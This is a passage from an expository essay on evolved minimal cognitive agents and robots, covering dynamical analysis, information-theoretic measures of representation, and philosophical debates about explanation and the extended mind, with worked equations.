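$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (1.5 - 1 - 1)g = -0.5g \quad \text{(live)}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = (1.5 - 1)g = 0.5g \quad \text{(recorded)}$$

Correcting the error takes two responsive agents. With a recording, an error of 0.01 grows to 1 in about nine time units. An error of zero would stay at zero with either a live partner or a recording, so the recording fails only once noise or a different start has introduced an error. If each agent could reduce the error at a rate of 2, an agent would also stay with a recording, so live encounters are not always necessary.

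Froese and Di Paolo traced how the failure unfolded inside the network. For each sensor reading, the motor neurons have a single attractor. In live runs the network reached neither attractor, because the agents met or parted too soon. One contact early in the best run lasted no more than about one time unit, while the time constants of the two motor neurons were 1.6 and 1.1. With the recording, a contact lasted too long because the partner did not move away. The network came close to the attractor for contact, and the agent slowed and lost its partner. The network then settled near the attractor for no contact, and the agent drifted off in the other direction. This agent supports both the transient claim and the loop claim, because its successful behaviour consists of unfinished transients and settling near an attractor is part of the failure.

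Frozen-input portraits can also mislead about what causes a rhythmic encounter. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo evolved circuits for a stricter version of the crossing task and found 26 that solved it reliably. They analyzed one in which three neurons would cycle forever if the sensor stayed at certain intermediate values. The agent moved back and forth across its partner because the sensor switched on and off as the agents crossed, not because of this cycle. Across all 26 circuits, having such a cycle did not predict whether an agent kept crossing its partner.

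Merritt and colleagues also gave this agent a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed frequency and distance. The decoy could not respond, but the agent kept crossing it at many combinations of frequency and distance, though surprisingly not at those of its own usual movement. A regular decoy may be easier to follow than a recording, which contains a partner's corrections to errors that the agent is no longer making. This agent did not need a responsive partner to maintain an encounter, so an agent that stays with something has not necessarily detected another agent.

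### Rhythms that pass through the body

The partner in these experiments can be an ordinary physical object. *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* (Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues, 2007) describes a ring-shaped robot called micro.eve, which stands on two rollers and turns by moving five weighted arms. A separate evolved network controls each arm. Each network has no internal feedback that could produce an oscillation, yet its output oscillates when the robot starts from rest.

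The rhythm comes from the motor. A sensor sends the arm's position to the network through a strong negative connection, so the network commands the opposite position. Inertia and friction delay the arm. When it reaches the commanded position, the command reverses and the arm swings back. The same combination of correction and delay destabilized the worked example of a slow network in an unstable world. The swinging starts the ring turning, and a signal from a rotation sensor then suppresses the oscillation.

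Hülse and colleagues found a similar loop in an evolved walking-leg controller with only four connections. A signal passes from the sensor at one joint through three motor neurons and returns to the sensor through the leg's movement. One of the neurons excites itself strongly enough to have two resting states, so it switches late and adds to the delay. It switched later at normal walking speed than in very slow movement, a lag that frozen-input portraits would not show.

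In another of their robots, which seeks light, the network itself produces the rhythm. A neuron with a strong negative connection to itself flips between 0 and 1 at every time step. The robot's body is too slow to follow and responds to the average, 0.5, which is the motor setting for stop. A recording of either robot's motor output would show an oscillation, but only the light-seeking robot's network can produce it without the body and environment.

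An experimenter can tell the two apart by holding the sensor readings constant. The light-seeking robot's neuron keeps flipping if the readings are ones that switch it on, whereas micro.eve's network stops oscillating. Replaying recorded input would not distinguish them. The recorded arm positions already contain the rhythm, so micro.eve's network would soon reproduce it from almost any starting state, even though the rhythm could not have arisen without the loop.

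## Information and representation measured inside evolved networks

Replaying recorded input can show whether a network needs to cause its own input, but not what the network has kept from earlier input. Some tasks require an agent to keep such information. For example, an agent that compares two objects needs a trace of the first if that object is gone by the time the second arrives. Researchers have looked for such traces inside evolved networks and have often found them, which is the strongest argument for studying the network itself.

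### Comparing an object with one that has gone

Beer and Paul Williams (2015), in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, analyzed agents that see two objects fall one after the other. The agent just watches the first object. As Beer describes the task, the agent must then catch a smaller second object but avoid one that is the same size or larger. The agent should catch an object 25 units wide if the first was 30 units wide, but avoid it if the first was 20, so it cannot choose correctly from the second object alone.

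The agent does not act while the first object falls, so it cannot record the object's size by moving, and any trace of the size must be in the network when this first stage ends. Beer and Williams measured how much information each neuron's state carried about the size from moment to moment, and so found where the network held it when the stage ended. In the second stage, they also measured how much information a neuron's state carried about which object was larger.

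Their measure was mutual information. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X:Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs at all. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose four of eight trials begin with a small object and four with a large one. Before we look at the network, our uncertainty about the size is one bit. One neuron is on after three of the large objects and one of the small ones. If it is on, the odds are three to one that the object was large, and our uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits. It falls by the same amount if the neuron is off. The neuron therefore carries 0.19 bits of information about size, although guesses based on it would be right three times in four. A neuron that was on after every large object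 and no small one would carry the full bit.

Measuring information requires a comparison across trials. If a neuron's output is 0.7, we can't infer anything about the first object until we know the neuron's output after objects of other sizes. A path through state space, by contrast, describes one trial, so measuring information is not a simplified form of dynamical analysis.

### How catching separates from avoiding

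In their dynamical analysis, Beer and Williams used the quasistatic approximation and plotted the network's attractors for the input at successive moments of the second object's fall. Early in the fall there is one attractor, and the network heads towards it in every trial. Later there are two, and the network turns towards one in trials that end in a catch and towards the other in trials that end in avoidance.

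This bifurcation makes two outcomes possible but does not choose between them. The choice depends on where the network's state is when the second attractor appears, and a simple equation shows how a small difference at that moment can decide it:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ay - y^3$$

While $a = -1$, the only attractor is $y = 0$. When $a$ changes to 1, zero becomes unstable and two attractors appear, at 1 (avoid) and −1 (catch). Let us suppose that $y$ is then one hundredth of the difference in width between the second object and the first. If the second object is 10 units wider, $y$ starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.9 after 3.0 time units. If it is only 1 unit wider, $y$ starts at 0.01 and takes 5.3 time units to reach 0.9. If the second object is narrower by the same amounts, $y$ takes the same values with the opposite sign and ends near −1.

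Suppose an observer can read $y$ only to the nearest tenth. When $a$ changes, the observer reads zero whether the object is 1 unit wider or 1 unit narrower, and so gets no information about which object is larger. About five time units later the observer gets a full bit, although nothing new has entered the network. The network's exact state already differed between the two cases, and the bifurcation amplified that difference until it was large enough to drive a motor. The model also predicts that close comparisons take longest, so an agent with little time should make most of its mistakes on objects of nearly equal size.

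In Beer and Williams's agent, the two analyses identify the same interval, when one neuron carried the most information about relative size and the catching and avoiding paths were furthest apart.

### Solutions that use the body and solutions that hardly do

Beer reports that "both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolve" for this one task. In a largely disembodied strategy, the network does nearly all the remembering and comparing, and the agent moves mainly to carry out the decision. In an embodied strategy, an agent might, for example, respond to the first object's disappearance by moving to a place that depends on that object's size, which would change its view of the second object. The agent's position would then hold part of the memory, and someone who recorded only the neurons would miss that part.

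This variety counts against any general version of the loop claim. These agents all had the same task, but some needed the loop for their judgement much more than others did. A researcher therefore has to find out which kind of agent has evolved rather than infer it from the task.

Networks can make such comparisons without a body. In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, a network receives a stimulus of some strength, then nothing for a while, then a second stimulus to compare with the first. The experimenter sets both stimuli, so the network's output cannot affect them. One could test an agent that has a body by holding it in place while the second object falls. If its neurons still distinguished larger objects from smaller ones, its movements would have contributed little to the judgement.

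Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical tools that a researcher can apply to any system, and asks what each reveals and how the two accounts connect. On this view, finding information about size in a neuron does not refute the dynamical approach, but it also gives opponents of that approach little support, since one can also compute the mutual information between a thermometer and the weather.

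### Three neurons that relearn a smell

In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) found internal states that do more than correlate with the world. Their agents meet two smells and two kinds of food, one edible and one inedible. Each smell signals one kind of food, until the pairing switches without warning. A successful agent opens its mouth for edible food and keeps it closed otherwise, using positive and negative reinforcement signals to detect when the pairing has switched.

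The search allowed up to six neurons, and the simplest successful agents had three. The connection strengths stay fixed during an agent's life, so the agent has to hold what it learns in the states of its neurons.

Phattanasri and colleagues first held inputs constant, as if a smell never faded, and mapped the resulting attractors and basins. They then ran the normal task many times and recorded the network's state only at the end of each smell and each reinforcement signal. These states fell into separate clusters.

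The researchers treated each cluster as one state and recorded which signals led from one cluster to another. This gave them a finite state machine, which is a list of states that specifies the next state for each possible input. The machine has two cycles, one for each rule about smells and food. While a rule holds, the network goes round the same cycle. After the rule changes, the agent responds wrongly, and negative reinforcement moves the network to the other cycle.

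An observer who knows which cluster the network is in can tell which rule the agent is following and how it will respond to the next smell. The same smell leads to opposite responses from different clusters. This is good evidence that the network has an internal state with a specific function, and three numbers are enough to identify that state.

Phattanasri and colleagues caution that the machine only summarizes how the circuit normally operates and is not equivalent to its dynamics. It cannot describe how long a signal lasts, for instance, and a smell that lasted ten times longer than usual might take the network to a region outside all the clusters. The clusters mark where the network is when a signal ends, and they are not necessarily attractors. An agent that settled fully each time might respond too slowly to the next signal.

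Any continuous system can be divided into discrete states, so finding a state machine that describes it proves little by itself. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, adds that some divisions are better than others by the standards of information theory. A practical test is whether trials in the same cluster that receive the same signal always move to the same next cluster. If they do not, the machine is missing a state that makes a difference to the agent.

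### Information beyond the sensors

A neuron may carry information about an object simply because the agent is looking at it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted to exclude such cases. A digital camera's internal state matches the scene in front of it closely, but only because the camera copies its input. They defined representation as the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors currently provide:

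$$R = H(E:M\,|\,S) = I(E:M) - I(E:M:S)$$

Here $E$ is the state of the environment, $M$ is the state of the hidden and motor neurons, and $S$ is the state of the sensors. The last term is the information that all three share. With $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ for the uncertainty about $X$, we can also write $R$ as

$$R = H(E,S) + H(M,S) - H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

For the camera, $M$ is a copy of $S$, so $R$ is zero no matter how sharp the picture is. When a block that moves left or right equally often has just passed out of view, the sensors carry no information about its direction. If a neuron stored the direction while the block was visible, $R$ is one bit.

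$R$ can also be larger than the ordinary mutual information between network and world. Suppose a neuron is on whenever a stored direction differs from a sensor's current reading, and the sensor is on half the time whichever way the block moves. The direction can be inferred exactly from the neuron and the sensor together, but not at all from the neuron alone. $I(E:M)$ is then zero and $R$ is one bit. A researcher who checked only for correlations between neurons and the world would miss this memory.

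### Blocks that fall diagonally

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's catching task that requires memory. The world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose left and right edges join. Blocks two or four squares wide fall diagonally, and the agent must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It has four sensors, two on each side of a gap two squares wide. Of the eight patterns these sensors can register, only three identify the size of the block. The agent must also compare readings from at least two moments to tell which way the block is moving.

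They evolved two types of controller, each with four sensory, ten hidden and two motor nodes. One was a neural network with evolvable wiring. The other was a "Markov brain", in which small logic gates read some nodes and set others to on or off. Each evolutionary run lasted 10,000 generations, and the agents faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction.

To calculate $R$, Marstaller and colleagues reduced the 1,600 possible states of the world to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. The current sensor readings already determine the first fact, so it cannot add to $R$. $R$ can therefore be at most three bits, one for each of the other facts.

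| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 200 | 200 |
| Best score after 10,000 generations | 80 of 80, in 18 searches | 77 of 80 |
| Rank correlation between $R$ and score at the end | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| How well sensors predicted the next motor command | rose, then fell | rose slightly |

Average $R$ rose over the generations in both types of controller, and rose further in the Markov brains, but it stayed below 0.8 bits. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that $R$ increases with fitness in both, but the correlations at the end of the searches support this only for the Markov brains. Any two quantities that rise over 10,000 generations will appear related, so the comparison between finished agents is the better test. In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring could not evolve, Marstaller and colleagues found that fitness increased while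 $R$ stayed about the same.

The neural networks may represent more than these figures suggest. Their hidden neurons take any value between −1 and 1, and Marstaller and colleagues converted each value to one of two, split at zero, before they calculated $R$. They argue that this conversion introduces no bias, but their argument applies when the range is divided very finely. Dividing it in two can only lose information. For example, a neuron with a value of 0.2 for small blocks and 0.8 for large ones distinguishes them perfectly, but both values are above zero, so the converted value contains no information about size.

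Marstaller and colleagues also compared the network's present state with the state of the world at earlier moments. $R$ was higher for one step back than for the present, peaked at two steps back, and fell at three. They attribute the peak to the time the network needs to process its input and detect a direction. Part of the increase could come more simply from memory of earlier sensor readings. The present readings do not determine whether a sensor was on one or two steps ago, so in these comparisons a network gains $R$ just by remembering that it saw something.

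### Carrying information and using it

$R$ shows that information is present, but not that the agent acts on it. Marstaller and colleagues use the motor commands of the Markov brains as evidence that it does. As these brains evolved, the sensors became worse at predicting the next command while the variety of commands stayed fairly constant, so something inside the network must have influenced the motors more. That influence need not have come from the stored size or direction of the block.

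A more direct test would be to change the stored information during a trial. If several nodes together encode the block's size, an experimenter could set them to their usual pattern for a block of the other size and see whether the agent now catches a block it should avoid. Marstaller and colleagues did a cruder version of this by forcing single nodes on or off to identify those with no effect on fitness.

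Finding the right nodes to change may be difficult. For one Markov brain with a perfect score, Marstaller and colleagues worked out the exact logical rule by which each of its eight active nodes changes. These rules describe the network completely, but they don't make it obvious how the agent succeeds. Measuring $R$ for each node made this clearer by showing that some nodes mostly carried one fact about the block and others carried several. But a group of nodes can carry more than the sum of what each carries alone, so measuring nodes one at a time can miss some of what the network represents.

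*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2022) extends the search to combined facts, such as whether a block is moving left and should be caught, in three Markov brains with perfect scores on a block-catching task. One of the facts, whether the block is one square wide, serves as a control because it is never true in the task, so a sound method should find no trace of it.

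### Why the weights alone do not determine $R$

$R$ describes something inside the network, but it cannot be calculated from the network alone. Marstaller and colleagues had to run each agent in its environment and record the states of all 16 nodes and the environment at the same time. Every probability in the formula comes from those recordings.

The same network can have a different $R$ in a different world. If blocks never change direction, the neuron that stores a block's direction carries one bit about its current direction after the block goes out of view. The same neuron carries no information about the current direction if blocks choose a direction at random at every step, even though its weights and response to input are unchanged.

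$R$ also depends on which facts the experimenters choose to ask about, and Marstaller and colleagues admit that their four reflect their own view of what matters. As Bullock warned, an agent's states may match something no observer has thought to list. The formula also counts the agent's position as part of the environment, so an agent that stored an object's size by standing in a certain place could do well with a low $R$.

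### Mirolli's search for states that stand in

Mirolli used Beer's own method of building simple agents and examining whether their internal states deserve to be called representations. To qualify, a state had to stand in for something. Marstaller and colleagues applied a similar idea when measuring representation: they subtracted the information that the sensors provide, since an agent does not need a stand-in for what it is currently sensing.

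In the first experiment, a simple categorization task, Mirolli found no representations. Agents with no internal states could also do well at the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether categorizing requires representations. Mirolli then made a small change that gave the agents more need of representations, and this time their internal states met the criterion.

Small changes to a task can easily have this effect. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014) describes a version of block-catching with blocks one or three squares wide. If two sensors are on at once, the block is wide, so the agent needs no memory to determine size. It still needs memory to determine direction, which no single reading contains. An agent could therefore pass a test for representation of one property and fail it for the other.

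Beer can accept Mirolli's result and keep his analysis of the circle-catching agent, which concerned one agent and a task that did not demand representations. He could add that the dynamics already describe the stand-in state and everything it does, so the word "representation" is only a label. Still, the label suggests swapping stored states, the same experiment proposed above for the Markov brains.

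Mirolli's two experiments also partly answer Bullock, who wanted proof that a dynamical approach can find representations where they exist. Mirolli found them in one task and not in the other, which at least suggests that the conclusion does not depend on the investigator's preference. The experiments do not show whether Beer's particular sequence of velocity maps and neuron contributions would have revealed them.

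### Knowing that a move is wrong

Clark's objection concerns agents that judge correctly and still act wrongly. Besides the child at the video game, Clark describes a person who understands a "Do Not Flush" sign on a faulty toilet and flushes anyway. The circle-catching agent cannot make this error, because it judges and acts with the same network and its movements are the only evidence of its judgements. Any wrong move therefore counts as a wrong judgement.

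Clark argues that, in people, partly separate systems seem to handle judgement and the control of movement. Keeping the two apart would also give misrepresentation a clear meaning, as an error in how the agent takes the world to be and not simply a failed action. Clark allows that judgement may depend on more than the brain, since a person can keep track of a number on their fingers or on paper.

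Beer could reply that the agent has no such gap because its task gave it no use for one, and that the mathematics allows for one. Suppose we evolve an agent with an extra output that must indicate whether to catch the object, and give it a heavy body that needs eight time units to reverse direction. If a circle turns into a diamond five time units before it arrives, the extra output can change in time but the body cannot. The agent would indicate "avoid" while still moving to catch the object. Equations for the whole system would describe both the output and the movement, and we could measure mutual information to find which neurons had registered the change.

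I doubt that Clark would be satisfied — a second output is only another action.

The extra output could count as a judgement only if it also guided other behaviour, such as how the agent approaches the next object.

Clark also asked whether researchers who study systems that do know the difference between circles and diamonds will really fail to find inner states that code for it. Beer and Williams's agent offers a partial answer. It has to judge which of two objects is larger, and the state of one of its neurons shows which is larger.

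### Larger tasks and larger networks

The psychologist Shimon Edelman titled his 2003 commentary on Beer's paper *But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations*. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels takes a similar position on robots. He accepts that many sensorimotor skills may not need representations of the kind used in symbolic AI, but argues that representations become crucial for higher levels of cognition. He proposes that robots could develop their own representations by playing language games with one another.

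Beer's defenders can reply that the small agents do not have to scale up to be useful. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that such models can reveal misconceptions about what certain behaviours require. For example, a single small agent that tells circles from diamonds without an internal shape detector refutes the assumption that the task requires one. This reply works for that behaviour but does not establish what planning or language would require.

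The agents that compare and remember give Edelman's side some support, because their networks carry information about things no longer in view. They give less support to the idea that cognition needs symbols. An object's size can persist in the continuously changing state of a few neurons, and these experiments did not require the agents to combine such states the way a sentence combines words.

The methods of analysis also become harder to apply as networks grow. Mapping the basins of a three-neuron network with ten starting values per neuron requires 1,000 starting states. The same grid for the 14 neurons of Beer's circle-catching agent requires 100 trillion. Searching every group of nodes for shared information is manageable for the 12 hidden and motor nodes of a Markov brain, which form 4,095 groups, but 100 nodes form about $10^{30}$. A summary like Phattanasri and colleagues' finite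 state machine avoids this problem if the network's activity falls into a few clusters during its task. A researcher can check for clusters by recording the network during the task, without mapping every possible state.

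## Philosophical arguments about what counts as an explanation

Every method described so far divides a system, either between the network and the world or between one neuron and the next. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that some systems are hard to divide this way and that minds may be among them. The paper began a long dispute about explanation, in which philosophers later used Beer's agents as test cases.

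### A governor for a steam engine

Van Gelder's example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two weighted arms hinged to it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing higher and close the valve that admits steam, which slows the engine down.

A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction, adjusting the valve and repeating. It would work in distinct steps and use symbols that stand for the speed. Van Gelder argued that the governor has neither. The speed changes the angle of the arms while the angle is changing the speed, so there is no moment when measuring ends and correcting begins. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (Weinberger and Allen, 2022) quotes his conclusion that the interaction is "much more subtle and complex"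 than the idea of representation can capture.

The arms obey

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\theta$ is their angle from the vertical, $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n\omega$ is the spindle's speed, $l$ is the length of the arms, $g$ is gravity and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. At a steady speed they come to rest where the first two terms cancel, at $\cos\theta = g/(l\,n^2\omega^2)$. Arms half a metre long rest at 39 degrees when the spindle makes 0.8 turns per second and at 60 degrees when it makes one. Below about 0.7 turns per second they hang straight down.

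Above that speed, every steady speed has its own arm angle, and the valve responds to the angle. William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, argued in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument concedes that Bechtel may have a point. Van Gelder's defenders can answer that the arms lag whenever the speed changes, so the angle often fails to match the speed. But a slow thermometer also lags, and it still indicates the temperature.

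Whatever we call the angle, the governor gives us reason to doubt that a system's work can be divided among its parts. The governor and the engine constantly influence each other, which philosophers call continuous reciprocal causation. Michael Wheeler, whom Zednik quotes, argues that the more of this a system contains, the harder it becomes to assign each part a distinct role.

Reciprocal causation can prevent us from dividing the credit for a behaviour between the parts of a system, but we may still be able to describe each part separately. In the earlier example of a slow network in an unstable world, whether the loop settled depended on the product $cT$, with $c$ from the world and $T$ from the network. Nobody can work out what share of the stability came from the network, just as nobody can work out what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Yet the network and the world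 each had an equation, and we found the condition for stability by combining the two.

### Quantities that are fixed in one equation and change in the next

Weinberger and Allen point out that van Gelder's own model of the governor relies on a division. The equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as a fixed number, which would be strictly true only if someone disconnected the arms from the valve. A second equation, which van Gelder gave only in outline, then lets the speed change with the valve's setting. This is the quasistatic approximation, which Weinberger and Allen also find in the analyses of the agents that relearn smells and those that compare the sizes of objects.

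One argument is that features of a model are poor evidence about how the system itself is divided. Differential equations make a model smooth, so its smoothness cannot show that the system has no natural steps. A modeller can also describe an agent and its world either as one system with a fixed law or as two systems with changing laws. The presence or absence of a boundary between agent and world in the equations therefore does not prove whether the system is divided there or forms an indivisible whole.

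A pair of simple equations makes this concrete:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y + x$$

Here $x$ and $y$ constantly affect each other. If we describe the same system by the sum $p = x + y$ and the difference $q = x - y$, the equations become

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -3q$$

and now neither quantity affects the other. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so the equations alone cannot determine whether the system contains two interacting parts or two independent ones.

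An experiment can give a reason to prefer one description. If $x$ is the position of an object and $y$ is the state of a neuron, someone can push the object without touching the neuron. That push changes $x$ alone but changes both $p$ and $q$.

A modeller can also choose the wrong quantities to treat as slow to change. In Weinberger and Allen's diagram of the governor, the arms take time to respond and the engine's speed adjusts to them immediately. For an engine with a very heavy flywheel, it would be more accurate to treat the speed as slow and the arms as quick.

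The same reasoning applies to dividing a smooth process into steps. The researchers who evolved the smell-learning agents described their finite state machine both as a mere summary and as something the circuits implement. Weinberger and Allen see no contradiction between these descriptions. Maps of the network under fixed inputs already show regions that lead to different responses, so we can check whether the machine's states and transitions match those regions.

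Those agents also differ from the governor in a way that matters for van Gelder's argument. The governor always settles toward one resting angle, and the position of its arms doesn't show whether a lighter load or a hotter fire caused a disturbance, whereas the state of the smell-learning network shows which rule has recently applied. Even if dividing the governor's activity into steps isn't useful, it may be useful for a system that learns.

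Van Gelder presented the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998). Beer has since distanced himself from any single hypothesis of this kind. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he considers the mathematical idea of a dynamical system too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything.

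### Equations that predict and equations that explain

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism that produces it. The model's variables should correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or their properties, and the dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations. In their view, a model that fails this test may predict the phenomenon well but only redescribes it.

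One of their cases is the HKB equation, which Aguilera and colleagues used to control their gradient-climbing robot. Its original subject was people wagging both index fingers. At low speeds, people can move their fingers as mirror images or in parallel, like most windscreen wipers. When they speed up, parallel movement gives way to mirrored movement, and slowing down again does not bring it back. The equation for the phase difference $\varphi$ between the fingers is

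$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

Mirrored movement corresponds to $\varphi = 0$ and parallel movement to $\varphi = 180$ degrees. A small disturbance to parallel movement grows at the rate $a - 4b$, so parallel movement is stable only if $b/a$ is above 0.25, and $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. A disturbance to mirrored movement always shrinks, at the rate $a + 4b$, which is why people who have switched to it do not switch back.

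These predictions are correct, but Zednik notes that $\varphi$ and $b/a$ describe observable features of the movement, not the nerves and muscles behind it. The equation applies when fingers behave as coupled oscillators, but it cannot be used to determine when they will. Nor can the equation alone be used to predict whether a particular nerve injury would abolish the switch.

Successful predictions are not enough to make the HKB equation an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and Gervais notes that the problems with equating explanation and prediction are well documented. Van Eck (2018) offers a better defence in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, arguing that a model can explain behaviour without specifying a mechanism if it shows how the behaviour would change under different task conditions, including environmental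 ones. The HKB equation shows how the behaviour changes with finger speed, but it leaves questions about nerves unanswered. Much of the dispute is therefore about which questions an explanation has to answer.

Simulated agents easily pass Kaplan and Craver's test, since nearly every variable in the equations is the state of a neuron or the position of something. But passing it does not complete the explanation, because Fitzpatrick still needed experiments.

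### A mechanism that includes the falling object

Zednik takes a position between van Gelder's and the mechanists'. On this view, researchers can use differential equations to describe either a law or a mechanism. The HKB equation describes a law, whereas Beer's analysis of the circle-catching agent describes a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose organized activity produces the behaviour.

In Zednik's reading, the mechanism has two parts, the embodied brain and the environment, which match Beer's division of the system. The maps for individual neurons belong to a lower level, because they explain the brain's contribution but not the environment's.

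Zednik finds a less detailed mechanism in a model of infant reaching by Esther Thelen and colleagues. Babies of 7 to 12 months often reach for the place where they found a toy before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The model adds together three influences on where the baby reaches: the permanent layout of the task, the latest cue and a memory of earlier reaches. It separates these operations without identifying which parts of the brain perform them.

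Beer could separate the operations of brain and environment, even though they constantly affect each other, because a velocity map defines the brain's contribution with the input held constant. The map also meets Carl Craver's practical requirement that a description of a mechanism should help someone control it, since altering regions of the map changed how often the agent caught objects. Zednik leaves open how well this method would work on much larger systems.

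Zednik uses another of Craver's rules to decide where a mechanism ends. Under this rule, a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon being explained and nothing else. The mechanism for converting sensor readings into motor commands therefore lies inside the agent, while the mechanism for scanning from side to side also includes the environment.

Bechtel rejects this extension for mental phenomena. He locates the mechanism in the mind or brain and treats the environment as a source of background conditions. He makes an exception for social behaviour, in which agents and their surroundings are closely intertwined. Zednik replies that researchers in embodied cognition find that single agents are also closely intertwined with their surroundings.

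Craver's rule does not settle this disagreement, because too many things qualify as relevant under it. People cannot catch a ball without oxygen, yet nobody counts air as part of the mechanism for catching. One way to separate background conditions from parts is to hold each thing steady at a normal value instead of removing it. People can still catch a ball when their oxygen supply is steady, but Beer's agent would stop scanning if its view of the object were held steady, because its velocity would settle.

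This test can also exclude the environment from the mechanism. By this test, the mechanism behind the rhythm of micro.eve, a ring-shaped robot, lies partly in the robot's body, but the mechanism behind the light-seeking robot's rhythm lies within the network, where a neuron keeps flipping even when the sensor readings are steady.

### Causing, explaining and being part of a mind

People who argue about these agents often conflate three claims: that the environment causes the behaviour, that the environment belongs in the explanation, and that the environment is part of the mind.

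Hardly anyone disputes that the environment is a cause of the agent's behavior. Replacing a circle with a diamond early in its fall changes what the agent does, just as pressing a button makes a doorbell ring. Someone who believes the whole explanation lies in the network can accept this.

Whether the environment belongs in the explanation depends on the agent and the question, and experiments can settle this case by case. The network and its recent input are enough to explain why a motor neuron is active at a given moment, and replaying that input from the same starting state would confirm this. To explain why the one-attractor agent that seeks lights keeps receiving the input that holds it in one of its two modes, we also need to know how its movements change the light it senses. The loop adds little to an explanation of how the largely disembodied agents compare two objects.

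The extended mind thesis is the claim that parts of the environment become parts of the mind when they are coupled to the brain in the right way. David Chalmers states it in the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* and gives his own iPhone as an example.

The experiments do not determine which way of explaining an agent is right. For example, one agent was between two lamps, and its position preserved the effect of a brief flash. Two people could agree on all its equations and on the result of every possible intervention, and still disagree about whether its position is part of its memory.

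Brancazio and Meyer discuss a real case of this kind, the slime mould. It leaves a trail of slime as it searches for food, and it avoids its old trails unless there is nowhere new to go. Some researchers call the trail an external memory. Certain oil droplets also leave chemical trails that alter their later movements. Brancazio and Meyer argue that this does not make the droplets cognitive, because avoiding trails saves the slime mould energy but does nothing for the droplets.

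Their standard ties cognition to a system's own needs for survival. A simulated agent of this kind has no such needs, so by that standard the agent between the lamps has no memory inside or outside its controller. By a standard that requires only that something function as a memory, the agent's position qualifies. The two standards rest on different views of what a mind is, and further measurements of the agent would not decide between them. Zednik's conclusion does not decide between them either, because a falling diamond can be part of the mechanism for scanning without being part of a mind.

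### What an invented agent can explain about other systems

Even a complete explanation of a simulated agent might not help us understand an animal. Physicists have an account of why very simple models can explain real things, and Brancazio and Meyer examine whether it applies to simulated agents. One model reproduces the flow of a fluid using a grid with far fewer points than the fluid has particles. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that the model explains the flow because the grid and the fluid share a few essential features, such as the conservation of certain quantities. Systems that behave alike because they share such features form a universality class.

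Patrick McGivern argued that if models of cognition explain in this way, a useful model must belong to the same class as its target, with the awkward consequence that it must itself be cognitive. Brancazio and Meyer reject the premise. Some oil droplets follow a gradient of acidity and can find the shortest path through a maze, much as bacteria follow chemicals. But the bacterium's movement serves its metabolism, while the droplet's does not help sustain the droplet. The same behaviour is therefore cognitive in one system and not in the other, so it does not mark out a class of cognitive systems. This argument depends on their definition of cognition, and someone who defined it by the type of internal processing would have to look for a class in other ways.

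They argue that Beer's models can expose wrong assumptions about what a behaviour requires and can also provide a concrete case for trying out a theory. Beer did this with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a simple simulated world called the Game of Life. One theory of life holds that a living thing's history of disturbances shapes how it responds to the next one. Beer subjected two identical gliders to different disturbances and then to the same one, which destroyed only one of them. He did not claim that either was alive.

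Zednik counts Beer's explanations as mechanistic and Brancazio and Meyer do not, but they have different systems in mind. Beer's analysis describes the mechanism of the simulated agent but not of any animal, since the agent's five interneurons do not correspond to particular cells in, say, a frog. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the agent therefore explains nothing about how a frog catches flies.

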